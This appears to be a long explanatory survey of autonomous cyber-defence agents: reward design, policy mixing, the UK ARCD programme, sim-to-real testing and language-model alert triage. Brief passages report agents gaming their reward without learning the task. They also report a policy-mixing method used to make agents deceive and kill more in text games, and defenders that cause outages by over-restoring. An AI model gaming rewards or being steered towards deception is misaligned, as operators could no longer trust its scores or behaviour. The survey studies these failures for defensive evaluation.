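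Designers usually fix the weights on a defender's goals before training, so the people who use the agent cannot change them. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Automated Resilient Cyber Defence* (2024), O'Driscoll, Hagen and colleagues trained eleven policies with different weights on defence and on users' access to services. They used an enlarged CAGE 2 network in which restoring a machine also stops services that its users might want.

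| Weight on defence | Weight on users | Security score | User access score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.0 | −687 | 2,360 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | −1,159 | 4,817 |
| 0.0 | 1.0 | −4,577 | 5,498 |

The middle policy doubled users' access but moderately reduced security. The policy that most favored access added little more access and let the attacker disrupt the operational server.

The researchers also swapped one policy for another halfway through an episode, and the defender's behaviour changed accordingly. An organisation could keep a stock of policies to switch between, but each one took about four hours to train, and the number needed grows quickly with the number of aims. The researchers tried to replace the stock with a single network that accepts a target for each aim. It took 48 hours to train and typically produced much the same results whatever target they gave it.

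### Simpler rewards

Part of the trouble may come from how designers write rewards. The CAGE 2 reward is dense, meaning it gives the agent feedback at almost every step. A sparse reward gives feedback only when the network reaches a particular state, such as having no compromised machines.

Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, compared the two in the simulators Yawning Titan, which they set up as a simple chain of 2 to 50 machines, and MiniCAGE, a faster version of CAGE 2. They trained 25 agents for each combination of settings and tested each agent for 1,000 episodes.

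Bates and colleagues scored every agent by the number of compromised machines, whatever reward it had trained on. Their count included machines that the attacker took and the defender cleaned within the same step, which simulators normally miss because they record the network only at the end of each step.

| Reward in training | Compromised machines, Yawning Titan | Compromised machines, MiniCAGE |
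|---|---|---|
| Sparse: bonus for a clean network | 2.69 | 1.29 |
| Sparse: penalty for the worst outcome | 10.29 | 2.77 |
| Sparse: both | 2.00 | 1.35 |
| Dense: penalty per compromised machine | 6.29 | not tested |
| Dense: hand-tuned, with penalties for actions | 6.21 | 1.41 |

In MiniCAGE, the worst outcome was disruption of the operational server. The MiniCAGE bonus also required the attacker to be in the user subnet, where it always keeps its first foothold.

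In Yawning Titan, agents trained on either of the two rewards with a bonus for a clean network did far better than those trained on dense rewards. On the 50-machine chain, with the attacker moving first in every step and decoys available, all 25 agents trained on either bonus reward found the best possible policy, while none trained on dense rewards did. When the order of moves varied at random, every method did poorly, with averages of 18 to 33 compromised machines.

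The agents learned least from the penalty for the worst outcome, because a defender meets that outcome less often as it improves. The bonus avoids this problem because every episode starts with a clean or nearly clean network, so the agent can earn the bonus from the beginning. Bates and colleagues therefore do not claim that sparse rewards are better in other fields.

The effect on reliability was mixed. Scores fluctuated less during training with sparse rewards, and in Yawning Titan the fluctuation was more than twenty times smaller. But in MiniCAGE, agents trained with a bonus differed more from one another at the end of training than agents trained on the hand-tuned reward did.

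The rewards also led to different risks. Agents trained on the CAGE 2 formula, which gives them little reason to restore user machines, spent most of their restores on the enterprise subnet, and the attacker had full control of an enterprise machine 21.8 times per 100-step episode. With the bonus alone, this fell to 1.3 times, and about 92% of the attacker's full-control access was on user machines. But the attacker disrupted the operational server more often, 0.28 times per episode instead of 0.03. In the worst 5% of cases, agents trained with the bonus alone had 3.1 compromised machines, compared with 2.0 for the hand-tuned reward. Bates and colleagues describe the sparse policies as lower-risk, which is true in Yawning Titan but not in the worst cases in MiniCAGE.

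Agents trained with the bonus alone restored machines less often in MiniCAGE, about 66 times per episode compared with 86, although nothing in their reward discouraged it. In Yawning Titan, when the attacker moved first, the same reward produced agents that restored a machine at every step. That was the best policy by the researchers' measure, but on a real network it would cause repeated outages. Hicks and colleagues recommend simulated users because a defender trained without them may stop attacks by disrupting normal work.

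In *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense*, Mukherjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) had a language model set the defender's rewards and penalties. Human experts had given the defender a penalty of 20 for each decoy it placed. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4 for a more proactive defender, one of the resulting designs gave a bonus of 20 instead. Using a language model saves experts some work, but someone still has to decide what kind of defender they want before training starts.

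### Mixing two policies

Mujtaba and her colleagues at Kitware, an American software company, leave the trained policy as it is and change how the agent uses it. At each step, the trained policy gives every available action a probability. A second policy, which favours an aim chosen by the operator, does the same. The agent then draws its action from a mixture of the two:

mixed = (1 − a) × trained + a × operator's

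The weight a ranges from 0, where the trained policy has full control, to 1, where the operator's policy does. Suppose the trained policy would restore the factory's operational server, but the operator wants to protect the payroll database.

| Action | Trained (a = 0) | a = 0.25 | a = 0.5 | a = 0.75 | Operator's (a = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the operational server | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
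| Keep monitoring | 0.20 | 0.175 | 0.15 | 0.125 | 0.10 |
| Restore the payroll database | 0.10 | 0.275 | 0.45 | 0.625 | 0.80 |

The database becomes the most likely choice once the weight a passes about 0.46. At a = 0.5, its probability is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.45, but the agent still restores the operational server 40% of the time.

The program computes the second policy automatically. For each action, a predictor estimates how much the action would help the chosen aim in the next step. The program measures the distance d between that estimate and the best attainable value, and gives the action a probability proportional to e⁻ᵈ. An action at distance 2 gets about 14% of the probability of an action at distance 0. Changing the aim changes these distances immediately, without retraining the original policy.

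The method comes from *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which used it to make agents in text-based adventure games deceive, steal and kill less often. As the weight rose, the agents behaved better but scored lower. The unmodified agents earned 29.7% of the available points on average, compared with 15.6% at a weight of 0.5. At full weight they earned 11.9%, about the same as an agent that acted at random.

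### The test on simulated networks

For the cyber experiment, the Kitware team added an authentication server, a database server and a web server to CAGE 2. They used four network sizes, from 16 machines with three critical servers to 61 machines with twelve. One simulated attacker wandered through the network looking for the critical servers, and another wandered but attacked the operational server. Three more knew the layout and went straight for the servers linked to one aim. The researchers trained five defenders for each setting, using different random seeds, and tested each over 100 episodes.

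They compared mixing with retraining, in which the defender earned a bonus during training for each action that served the chosen aim. They also tested an adaptive version of mixing, which sets *a* to 1 when the defender detects that the attacker has disrupted a relevant server and returns it to 0 when the disruption ends.

The table gives results for the confidentiality aim against the first attacker. "Agreement" is the share of steps in which the defender chose an action that served the aim. "Score" is the CAGE 2 reward, which does not account for the critical servers. "Damage" is a version of Cadet's measure that weights confidentiality at 0.6 and each other aim at 0.2. Episodes were longer on the larger network, so scores can be compared only within a network.

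| Defender | Agreement, 16 machines | Score, 16 machines | Damage, 16 machines | Agreement, 61 machines | Score, 61 machines | Damage, 61 machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring only | 0.00 | −3,199 | 0.61 | 0.00 | −9,248 | 0.63 |
| Trained policy | 0.00 | −588 | 0.61 | 0.00 | −2,358 | 0.61 |
| Mixed, a = 0.5 | 0.53 | −991 | 0.29 | 0.50 | −4,560 | 0.31 |
| Operator's policy, a = 1 | 1.00 | −3,648 | 0.27 | 1.00 | −16,992 | 0.31 |
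| Adaptive | 0.52 | −970 | 0.28 | 0.52 | −4,332 | 0.32 |
| Retrained, largest bonus | 0.90 | −723 | 0.27 | 0.06 | −4,028 | 0.35 |

Damage figures are better evidence of whether mixing works than agreement, which the method nearly guarantees. An equal mixture serves the operator's aim about half the time because the operator's policy always served it and the trained policy never did. On the small network, an equal mixture cut damage by about half and lowered the score by 404 points. Raising the operator's policy's weight to 1 lowered the score by another 2,657 points and hardly reduced the damage further.

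At full weight, the defender scored worse than a program that only watched. Cadet and colleagues observed that an unopposed attacker keeps hitting the first critical server it takes, and in Kitware's version those hits do not count towards the score. The defender may have scored worse because driving the attacker off that server sends it to machines where hits do count.

The adaptive version is most useful when the attacker leaves the critical servers alone. Against the attacker that targeted the operational server on the small network, it scored −731, almost the same as the trained policy's −729. The equal mixture scored −804 because it kept diverting effort to servers that were not under attack. When the critical servers were attacked, the adaptive version did only slightly better than the equal mixture. It reacts one step after the damage begins, and the researchers suggest having it switch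 priorities in response to earlier warning signs instead. Real networks run continuously rather than in steps, as Hicks and colleagues point out, so it is hard to say how long that delay would be in practice.

Retraining was the best option on the small network, with low damage and the smallest loss of score. Mujtaba and colleagues report that it collapsed on larger networks, possibly because the bonus became too rare among so many states and actions. For availability, retraining failed completely at 61 machines, where the retrained defender did no better than the original policy. For confidentiality, agreement fell to 0.06, but damage was only slightly higher than with mixing and the score was slightly better. All the retrained agents used the same training settings as the original agents, so better tuning might have helped. Mixing also required some training, since each network size needed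 its own trained defender.

The adaptive defender's overall results depended on which aim it was given. When the aim was availability, it had to protect all the critical servers, and on the largest network it scored −17,074, a loss about seven times the original policy's and nearly twice that of monitoring alone. When the aim was integrity, it nearly eliminated integrity losses on the small network within 20 steps, but overall damage fell only from 0.61 to 0.54 because the attacker could still harm the database, which that aim did not cover. Mujtaba and colleagues' description of the adaptive version as "balanced and practical" fits the confidentiality results better than these.

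### What the operator can control

With this method, an operator could redirect a defender during an attack by choosing a different aim or weight. However, the simulator defines each aim only by which servers to protect. Confidentiality means preventing successful attacks on the authentication and database servers, integrity means the same for the authentication and web servers, and availability covers all three types. A successful attack on a database server therefore counts as a loss of both confidentiality and availability. The experiment shows that an operator can steer a defender towards particular servers, but it provides much less evidence about the choice between restoring a database and leaving it running while someone copies it.

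The weight also makes some actions more likely without ruling any out. An operator who must keep the payroll server running until payday needs a rule that removes "restore" from the actions available for that machine. Cadet and colleagues used restrictions of this kind to make a defender respond faster. When their agent detected a compromise, it could choose only among recovery actions, and successful attacks on critical servers fell from 99 to 29 per episode. Adding a rule to set up decoys in advance reduced them to 2. Kang, Yun and Choi (2026), in *SecODD*, propose a broader framework that would authorise autonomous defence only when its actions are "bounded, interruptible, recoverable, and reconstructable from evidence", and mixing alone does not make them bounded.

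The predictors can also be wrong. In the text games they averaged 88.8% accuracy. On a network they would have to work from incomplete alerts, and an intruder might learn to exploit that. For example, the intruder could fake a disruption on the database to draw an adaptive defender away from the operational server.

Anyone who gains access to the settings could do more harm. In the text games, Mujtaba and colleagues took agents trained to behave well and used the same method to make them deceive and kill more, in some cases almost as much as agents without that training. They present this as a way to correct mistaken training, but it also means an organisation would have to protect the weight and the choice of aim as carefully as the servers.

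No human operators took part in the cyber experiment. The researchers chose the defender's aims and the fixed weights, and in the adaptive version a rule switched its priorities. It remains untested whether an analyst could pick a sensible weight during a real incident, or would notice that the defender had changed its priorities.

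## The UK military research programme: from simulation to real networks

Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence (ARCD) was a British research programme that tried to move cyber-defence agents trained by machine learning from simulators to working equipment. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the research agency of the UK's Ministry of Defence, funded it. According to Frazer-Nash's *ARCD Track 1 Newsletter* (2025), the aspiration was "'Full Auto' Cyber Defence" for military platforms such as ships, vehicles and aircraft. The armed forces can seldom post a skilled cyber defender to every platform at the front, so often no analyst would be available to respond to an attack.

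### Partners and simulators

Frazer-Nash, an engineering consultancy, managed the firms that built the agents. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, supplied the training environments and evaluated the results, as its *Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence* explains. The builders therefore did not do all the evaluation themselves. Frazer-Nash placed more than 100 research tasks worth over £20 million with suppliers that included BAE Systems, BT, small companies and universities. The Alan Turing Institute worked with both sides of the programme. The newsletter describes a four-year project ending in March 2025, but Frazer-Nash's *Realising the potential of autonomous cyber defence* (2025) dates the funding from March 2022, only three years before that.

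Hicks and colleagues describe four environments of increasing realism that the programme built. Yawning Titan reduces a network to points and lines so that researchers can try out ideas quickly. PrimAITE adds the normal traffic of a working network and the services that its users depend on. Both are simulators, which calculate what an attack or a defence would do. Imaginary Yak is an emulator, which runs real software on virtual machines, so an order to stop a program really stops one. PalisAIDE, the most realistic, combines virtual machines with physical hardware. More than 20 projects were using PrimAITE by the time QinetiQ released it. The plan was to train an agent in PrimAITE and then move it to PalisAIDE.

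### What the six projects found

In August 2024, the programme reported on six of its more mature projects at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. One project compared a learned defender with rules that the team had written with the help of an expert who had more than ten years' experience. The attack was a simple denial of service, which floods a system until it stops responding, and the test ran entirely in PrimAITE. The two defences were roughly even, with the learned defender scoring higher in about half of the cases.

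The learned agent did better when circumstances changed. After the developers gave defenders new actions, it quickly reached near-perfect scores, whereas rewriting the rules would have taken a prohibitive amount of work. It also coped with an accidental network misconfiguration that the rules had missed. Since hand-written rules also won the fourth CAGE challenge, the argument for learning seems to depend more on the work of keeping rules up to date than on how well good rules perform.

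A project led by BMT, a maritime engineering company, compared one defender with several. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Maritime Operational Technology Cyber Security* (2024) introduces the project's simulator of a ship's control system for propulsion and chilled water. Defenders could contain an infection, remove it or return equipment to service. A single learned defender rarely won, but a team often did. In one run, one agent specialised in containing infections and another in removing them, without being assigned those roles. Teams still won more than 95% of the time when a quarter of the alerts never reached them, and they could learn a successful defence even when each action had only a 50% chance of working.

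Cambridge Consultants studied a convoy of supply lorries in which only the leading vehicle has a driver. The agents' reward depended on the mission's outcome, with each lorry earning 5 points for arriving on time with its cargo, 4 for arriving late with it, 2 for arriving empty and none if it never arrived. A commander could understand and dispute those numbers, which is an advantage. The evidence that the agents worked was limited, because the published results compared them only with agents that acted at random.

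BT worked on a learned attacker to give defenders a less predictable opponent to train against. Staff who defend BT's own networks described how intruders behave, and researchers turned those descriptions into rewards for the attacker. With training, the attacker made fewer invalid moves and needed fewer steps to reach its target on a network of ten machines.

### A staged attack on physical equipment

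The project that went furthest towards a real network was the Virtual Incident Response Analyst (VIRA), by the company Exalens. VIRA is meant to contain an attack until a specialist can repair the damage, either by acting itself or by recommending a step to a non-expert operator.

The team tested VIRA on physical sensors, a small robot, servers and laptops. The intruder set up a channel for controlling a machine remotely, scanned the network and then tried to guess passwords. VIRA responded to the remote-control channel and the password guessing by dismissing an alert and then blocking the specific type of connection between the offending machine and its target. It blocked the scanning machine more broadly because that machine had already behaved suspiciously. The researchers judged all three responses suitable and comparable to a human defender's.

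This was a small end-to-end demonstration, in which the agent detected an attack and responded to it without a simulator in between. The researchers published three example responses instead of a success rate over many attacks. They put "real" in quotation marks when they described the attack and the network, which is fair because they staged the attack themselves on a test bed they had assembled.

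Two further trials used military equipment. Exalens and Frazer-Nash put VIRA on a Dstl drone, and the first field trials showed that it could carry out its responses there. BMT and Dstl installed the maritime defenders on a stand-in for a Royal Navy platform management system at Porton Down, Dstl's site in Wiltshire. Dstl wrote software to translate between the agents and the equipment. Frazer-Nash believes the installation was a world first for military industrial control systems. It reports that the agents ran on the equipment but gives no figures for how well they defended it.

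### Why a good score in simulation may not last

A policy often performs worse on a real network than in the simulator where it was trained. Hicks and colleagues divide this loss, called the sim-to-real gap, into two parts. One is the virtualisation gap, the difference between the simulated machines, users and attackers and the real ones. An agent trained on a live network, with real users and intruders, would have no virtualisation gap.

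It would still have a modelling gap, because somebody has to turn the network into observations, actions, steps and a reward, and they can do this badly even with a perfect copy of the network. The payroll system illustrates each part.

| Gap | Part | In training | On the real network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtualisation | Machines | The server restarts cleanly every time | It fails to restart because another service is down |
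| Virtualisation | Users | Clerks log in from the office at nine | One finishes the pay run from a hotel at night |
| Virtualisation | Attackers | The intruder heads straight for the salary files | The intruder waits for three months |
| Modelling | Observations | A flag shows that the server is compromised | Monitoring tools give only ambiguous alerts |
| Modelling | Actions | "Restore" is a single choice | Restoring takes many commands, some of which fail |
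| Modelling | Timing | Attacker and defender take turns | The intruder keeps working during the restore |
| Modelling | Reward | Restoring a laptop costs as much as restoring the server | Staff barely notice one and cannot be paid without the other |

Hicks and colleagues call the flag in the fourth row a "magic" observation because no real monitoring tool could supply it. A designer can also make the opposite mistake and compress the alerts so much that the agent has less information than an analyst would. Dividing training into short episodes favours quick wins and hides any attack that takes longer than one episode to develop.

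A more detailed simulator can therefore close only part of the gap. Added detail also lengthens training, and a half-realistic simulator may add complexity without matching the real system's behaviour. The workshop advised starting with the smallest version of the problem that still contains the important decisions, checking it against real software, and adding realism in stages.

ARCD had mixed results when moving agents out of simulation. Frazer-Nash reports that agents trained in PrimAITE could transfer to the Imaginary Yak emulator. Hicks and colleagues cite a QinetiQ engineer's account of the move to PalisAIDE, which had some success but took a great deal of engineering. Outside ARCD, the drop in performance can be large. *FOE-Dreamer* (November 2026), a paper on training defenders with fewer interactions, cites success rates as low as 66% when policies move from simulation to emulation.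 The paper's own "operational network" is also emulated, with real software but no real attackers or users.

### Thirty-seven machines and five people

The most informative public test of such a transfer comes from Sweden. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) trained autonomous defenders in a simulator and tested them on 37 virtual machines at the Swedish Defence Research Agency. The earlier tests they found on running networks had all used fewer than ten machines. In each two-hour run, an automated attacker either explored the network widely or took the fastest route to a machine called "payroll", while simulated staff sent emails and opened files.

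The defenders had two commands, one to shut a machine down and one to isolate it from the rest of the network. They could not reverse either one. An outside party had rated the importance of every machine from 1 to 5 for confidentiality, integrity and availability. At each step the defender incurred a penalty for machines the intruder controlled and for machines the defender had taken out of service. The penalty for isolation was half that for a shutdown. The researchers also gave the task to five people with experience of reading security logs.

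The table gives the average total cost with simulated staff present, so lower is better.

| Defender | Attacker that explores | Attacker that heads for payroll |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 10,875 | 2,883 |
| Hand-written rule | 12,157 | 9,525 |
| Learned, trained on perfect alerts | 14,270 | 13,205 |
| Learned, trained with some false alerts | 8,597 | 5,812 |
| People | 2,875 | 2,956 |

The better learned agent clearly beat the hand-written rule. But when the attacker headed for payroll, every automated defender did more harm than the attack would have done alone. The agent trained on perfect alerts kept that intruder out better than the people did, with an attack cost of 1,435 compared with their 2,141. But taking machines out of service added another 11,770 to the agent's total, compared with 815 for the people.

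False alerts explain most of this. Ordinary work by the simulated staff triggered them, and an agent that had never met a false alert in training treated each one as an attack. Adding a 1% error rate to the training made the agent more cautious, and it waited in 94% of steps instead of 85%. On the running network, the false alert rate with staff present was about 3.3% for each type of attack step, so even the improved training included too few false alerts.

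The human result comes from only five people, who did no better against the payroll attack than if they had left the network alone. The costs also depend on ratings that put a high value on keeping machines available. An organisation more worried about theft than interruption would judge the aggressive agent less harshly. Still, Nyberg and colleagues consider the approach far from practical for a real organisation, mainly because it is so sensitive to false alerts.

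### Networks the defender has never seen

A defender that needs retraining whenever a machine joins or leaves the network would be of little use on a deployed platform. The last of the six ARCD projects, by the company Trustworthy AI, addressed this problem. The team used GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, to generate 80 military networks, which security specialists checked for realism. It set aside 60 for training and 20 for testing. The agents read each network as a graph, as KEEP does. Agents trained on more networks did better on the 20 they had never seen.

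Another ARCD team, at the Smith Institute, let defenders share their beliefs about an attack with their neighbours. Agents trained on one nine-machine network won 93.5% of the time on a different nine-machine network, compared with 94.4% for agents trained on that second network. On a network of 50 machines, they won 88.4% of the time. The programme called these early results indicative. Apart from this work, the largest network the programme's learned agents had defended as of August 2024 had about twenty machines, while real networks can have thousands.

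In November 2025, Dudman and Bull of Riskaware, an ARCD supplier, published TERLA, a four-step design for defending networks of different shapes and sizes.

1. The agent turns its alerts into a graph of the network.
2. A neural network condenses the graph into 70 numbers, however many machines there are.
3. The policy uses those numbers to choose one of five actions, such as "re-image the most compromised host" (a Restore).
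4. A fixed rule works out from the alerts which machine that is.

The policy does not have to learn about individual machines, and the list of actions stays the same when the network grows. A reviewer can also read the choice in plain words. The weak point is the fourth step, because several machines may have the same pattern of alerts, and the rule then takes the first one it finds.

Dudman and Bull tested TERLA only in the CAGE 4 simulator, with 100 episodes for each type of defender.

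| Defender | Average score | Share of damage avoided |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | −6,650 | 0% |
| Random actions | −5,150 | 23% |
| Standard learned agents | −2,825 | 58% |
| TERLA, a separate agent for each part | −2,773 | 58% |
| TERLA, copies of a single agent | −2,048 | 69% |

TERLA agents also acted in only 6–7% of steps, compared with about a third for the standard agents. Given the Swedish results, acting less often looks valuable.

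The test supports a narrower claim than the paper's title, which describes a defender for real-world networks. The single agent had trained in every part of the network, so the test shows that one policy can handle parts of different sizes, but not that it can defend an unfamiliar network. KEEP avoided about 97% of the damage in the same simulator, though Dudman and Bull point out that teams designed the leading contest entries specifically to win.

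The Swedish test provides a little evidence from running machines. Its researchers randomly removed some of three minor machines before each attack. This made no significant difference to any defender, but losing a print server is a mild change.

### What a buyer would want to know

An armed force deciding whether to let an agent act would need evidence in terms that matter to it, because an average reward can mislead. In one ARCD project, Decision Lab built a tool that detected agents whose rewards rose throughout training although they were not learning to complete their task.

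QinetiQ developed a six-phase process for Dstl that repeatedly tests an agent, identifies the main risks and updates them as evidence comes in. QinetiQ's *Rising cyber threats and workforce gaps* describes how the process worked on the programme's Demonstration Agent. Three other companies built and trained the agents. QinetiQ evaluated them independently in PrimAITE, then moved the best one to PalisAIDE. Both environments represented a military communications network with two types of attacker, various users and four mission objectives.

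The evaluators measured how far the users achieved those objectives. They first ran the network without an attacker or a defender to establish a baseline. Next they measured the damage from an attack and how much of it the agent could repair. They also ran the agent without an attack to measure directly the harm it did through false alarms. Finally, they varied the scenario to see whether the results held. Comparing the two environments revealed differences in configuration that affected the agent, and suggested that more varied training would make it more robust.

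The Swedish experiment shows why these are the right comparisons. Without its "no defence" row, a buyer would see only that the learned agent had beaten the rule. QinetiQ published its method and general findings but no scores, so an outsider cannot tell how well the Demonstration Agent did.

A buyer should also ask whether each agent was trained several times from different random starting points, and for a report of which machines the attacker reached and where the defender acted. Hicks and colleagues recommend both. The buyer should also ask how the agent performs against learned attackers. BAE Systems, like Potteiger and colleagues, found that such attackers could exploit the winner of the second CAGE challenge, and then made its own agents harder to exploit by training them against a range of learned opponents. Human attackers would be an even harder test. Frazer-Nash planned a first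 exercise in which Accenture specialists would spend five days attacking an emulated network defended by Trustworthy AI's agent.

Explanations also need testing on the people who will read them. BMT and Mind Foundry, an AI company, showed cyber staff the history of an incident and a numerical score for each factor behind an agent's decision. The staff could work out from the history why the agent had acted, but they struggled with negative scores. Explanations mattered most when the staff disagreed with the agent, which is when a person might need to intervene.

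The second version of VIRA was to be the first ARCD agent with "rules of engagement" that restrict its choice of actions. QinetiQ says that moving agents from demonstration to deployment still requires agreed standards for accepting them, better teamwork between agents and people, and better tools for connecting agents to military systems.

### From full automation to helping analysts

By the final year, some of the programme's work could be used without trusting an agent to act on its own. Frazer-Nash reported that several concepts were "now exploitable to support human cyber defenders". Most came from the part of ARCD meant to tell future agents what was happening on a network, which human defenders also needed to know.

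One of these tools, by Riskaware, examines network traffic to work out which devices are critical. Another, by Elemendar, turns written threat reports into structured data. The Ministry of Defence was trialling both in early 2025, and an RAF unit was trying a third tool that shows how an attack could affect a mission. These tools can be wrong too, but an analyst can check their output before it affects the network.

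The programme kept its original aim. Tulpa, a company that studies how people work with machines, interviewed more than ten military stakeholders and built a prototype console for supervising defensive agents at different levels of autonomy. Users could set an agent's policy, watch it work, correct it and review its actions afterwards. Tulpa was also to draw up a roadmap from existing technology to "full auto". *Realising the potential of autonomous cyber defence* confirms that military users evaluated the prototypes, but does not report which level of autonomy they preferred.

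ARCD ended in March 2025. That July, Frazer-Nash's *New contract award to extend UK Defence Cyber research* (2025) announced ARCD's successor, a two-year project called Autonomous Defensive Cyber. Despite the name, its stated focus is situational awareness, or helping human users and future teams of humans and AI know what is happening on a network. Dstl wants outcomes "that can be used in everyday practice". The simulators also remained in use, and Hicks and colleagues cite a fourth version of PrimAITE in February 2026.

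Dudman and Bull recommend a similar order for TERLA. They would first connect it to real intrusion alerts on an emulated network and have it advise people. This would let researchers study how operators respond to its recommendations before it acts alone.

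## AI assistants for security analysts

Dudman and Bull wanted their agent to advise people before it acted alone. Language-model assistants already advise analysts in some security operations centres on which alerts matter. Researchers have watched analysts use them on real alerts and have run a randomised trial with professionals, so we have better evidence of how people handle an agent's advice from this work than from the military projects.

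### One alert, from detection to closing

A company's SIEM (security information and event management system) collects logs from many machines and raises an alert when it finds a suspicious pattern. In the payroll case, the night-time login from abroad with the clerk's password matches one of the SIEM's rules, and the resulting alert goes into a queue. A tier-1 analyst then does the first check, called triage. The analyst opens the alert, gathers evidence, and either closes it or escalates it to a more experienced colleague.

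Most alerts turn out to be harmless, often even though the detection rule worked as intended. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) call an alert a "benign trigger" when the suspicious pattern is real but has an innocent explanation that depends on local circumstances, such as a clerk finishing payroll from a hotel.

An assistant can help with five jobs along the way.

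| Job | What the assistant does with the payroll alert | What the analyst still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | Moves it to the top of the queue | The verdict on every alert she reaches |
| Gathering context | Looks up the clerk's device, earlier logins and the foreign address | The verdict, using evidence the assistant selected |
| Explaining | Describes in plain words what the account did on the server | The verdict |
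| Recommending | Suggests locking the account | Whether to follow the suggestion |
| Closing unaided | Marks the alert harmless and takes it out of the queue | Nothing |

The first four jobs leave the decision with the analyst, at least formally. Ranking has more influence than it seems to, because analysts may never reach the bottom of a long queue. *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024) cites an estimate that as many as 67% of security incidents go unresolved. Closing is the only job that removes the analyst altogether, and it saves the most work.

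### How the rarity of attacks changes the arithmetic

Suppose a centre receives 10,000 alerts a day, of which 10 come from real attacks. The assistant catches 95% of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless alerts. Each day it passes on:

10 × 0.95 = 9.5 real attacks

9,990 × 0.01 = 99.9 harmless alerts

The analysts therefore receive about 109 alerts, of which about 9% are real attacks. The assistant closes the other 9,890 or so, and misses one attack every two days on average by doing so.

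Reviewing 10,000 alerts a day at ten minutes each would take 1,667 hours, while reviewing 109 takes about 18. But about ten in every eleven alerts the assistant passes on are harmless, so an analyst who reviews only those has good reason to expect that the next one will be harmless too. She also never sees the attacks the assistant missed, and her queue would look almost the same if the assistant missed one attack a year.

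Checking a random sample of the closed alerts catches few of the attacks the assistant misses. If a colleague re-examined 100 closed alerts every day and recognised every attack among them, she would find a missed one about every 200 days. By then the assistant would have missed about 100. A centre can measure the miss rate better by staging its own attacks and counting how many of the resulting alerts the assistant closes.

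The two error rates do different damage, as a few variations show.

| Attacks caught | Harmless alerts wrongly flagged | Passed on per day | Share that are real | Analysts' time | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 109 | 9% | 18 hours | One every 2 days |
| 95% | 0.5% | 59 | 16% | 10 hours | One every 2 days |
| 99% | 1% | 110 | 9% | 18 hours | One every 10 days |
| 99% | 3% | 310 | 3% | 52 hours | One every 10 days |

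Fewer false flags save analysts time but don't reduce missed attacks. Many practitioners would accept something like the last row. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 people who work in security operations at 17 organisations, and most wanted language models to lean towards false alarms. Their main worry had shifted from false alarms to attacks that an over-trusted model might mislabel as harmless. The drawback is a queue in which 97% of alerts are harmless, which is hard to keep reading carefully.

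The arithmetic also treats each attack as a single alert, but a real intrusion may set off several. If an intrusion set off three alerts and the assistant had an independent 5% chance of missing each one, it would miss all three only once in 8,000 intrusions. The misses are unlikely to be independent, though, because whatever made the first alert look harmless may well make the next one look harmless too.

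### Can a language model triage that well?

Tsegai and colleagues tested language-model agents on 1,247 alerts from four days of recorded network activity that included a multi-stage attack. The attack produced 225 of the alerts. Each agent received one alert at a time, searched the logs for evidence, and then dismissed or escalated the alert.

Tsegai and colleagues first tried five common ways of organising such an agent, from a single pass with a few searches to several investigations followed by a vote. The best of the five missed 40.4% of the attack alerts and the worst missed 70.2%. The agents tended to treat an empty search as evidence that an alert was harmless, although it showed only that one search had found nothing. Four of the five also retrieved fewer records before dismissing an alert than before escalating one, whereas a careful analyst would want more evidence before dismissing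 it.

Having an agent review its own verdicts within the same line of reasoning made them less accurate. One review method corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong ones, and another corrected 25 but got 132 wrong that had been right.

The researchers then built AIDA, a system of four agents. The first plans the investigation and proposes a verdict, and the second runs the searches. The third works in a separate context and looks for gaps in the verdict or evidence against it. The fourth makes the decision and can order another round of investigation first. It requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. AIDA missed only 3.1% of the attack alerts and escalated 18.4% of all alerts.

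By those figures, AIDA wrongly flagged about 1.1% of the harmless alerts, so its error rates are close to those in the worked example. About 95% of its escalations were real attacks, but only because attacks made up 18% of the test alerts. If 10 of 10,000 daily alerts were attacks, the same error rates would produce about 121 escalations a day, of which 8% would be real attacks.

The test may also have been easier than it looks. Two detection rules for web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A filter that escalated everything from those two rules would have caught 97.8% of the attack alerts with no false alarms, better than AIDA did. The agents did not have this information, so the experiment still helps explain why they dismiss attacks. But it is weaker evidence that AIDA would work in a centre where attackers and ordinary users trigger the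 same rules.

### Assistants in working centres

Analysts have mostly used language models for small tasks. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) studied 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. In the largest group, 31% of queries, analysts asked the model to explain, analyse or write commands, typically "what does this do?". Another 22% were requests to draft or polish text, and 11% concerned code. Three-quarters of the multi-step conversations had only two or three queries.

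Singh and colleagues conclude that the analysts used the model to make sense of evidence and made the decisions themselves. The set-up made this likely, because the model could hardly have judged a whole alert. It had no access to the centre's systems, and company policy barred the analysts from giving it confidential data. Use was voluntary and uneven, and one analyst sent about 600 of the queries. The researchers did not assess whether the model's answers were right.

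A more recent assistant did much more of the investigation. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Al Faisal and colleagues, 2026) describes how two doctoral students worked as tier-1 analysts at a large university for about fourteen months and built an assistant based on the work they found there. To process a typical alert, an analyst checked the reputation of an outside address, found which machine inside the university had contacted it, and traced that machine to a device and its owner. Analysts spent much of a shift copying values between browser tabs. The assistant, called the Companion, ran these searches and drafted a report. It had read-only access to the centre's systems, so it could not close tickets or disable accounts.

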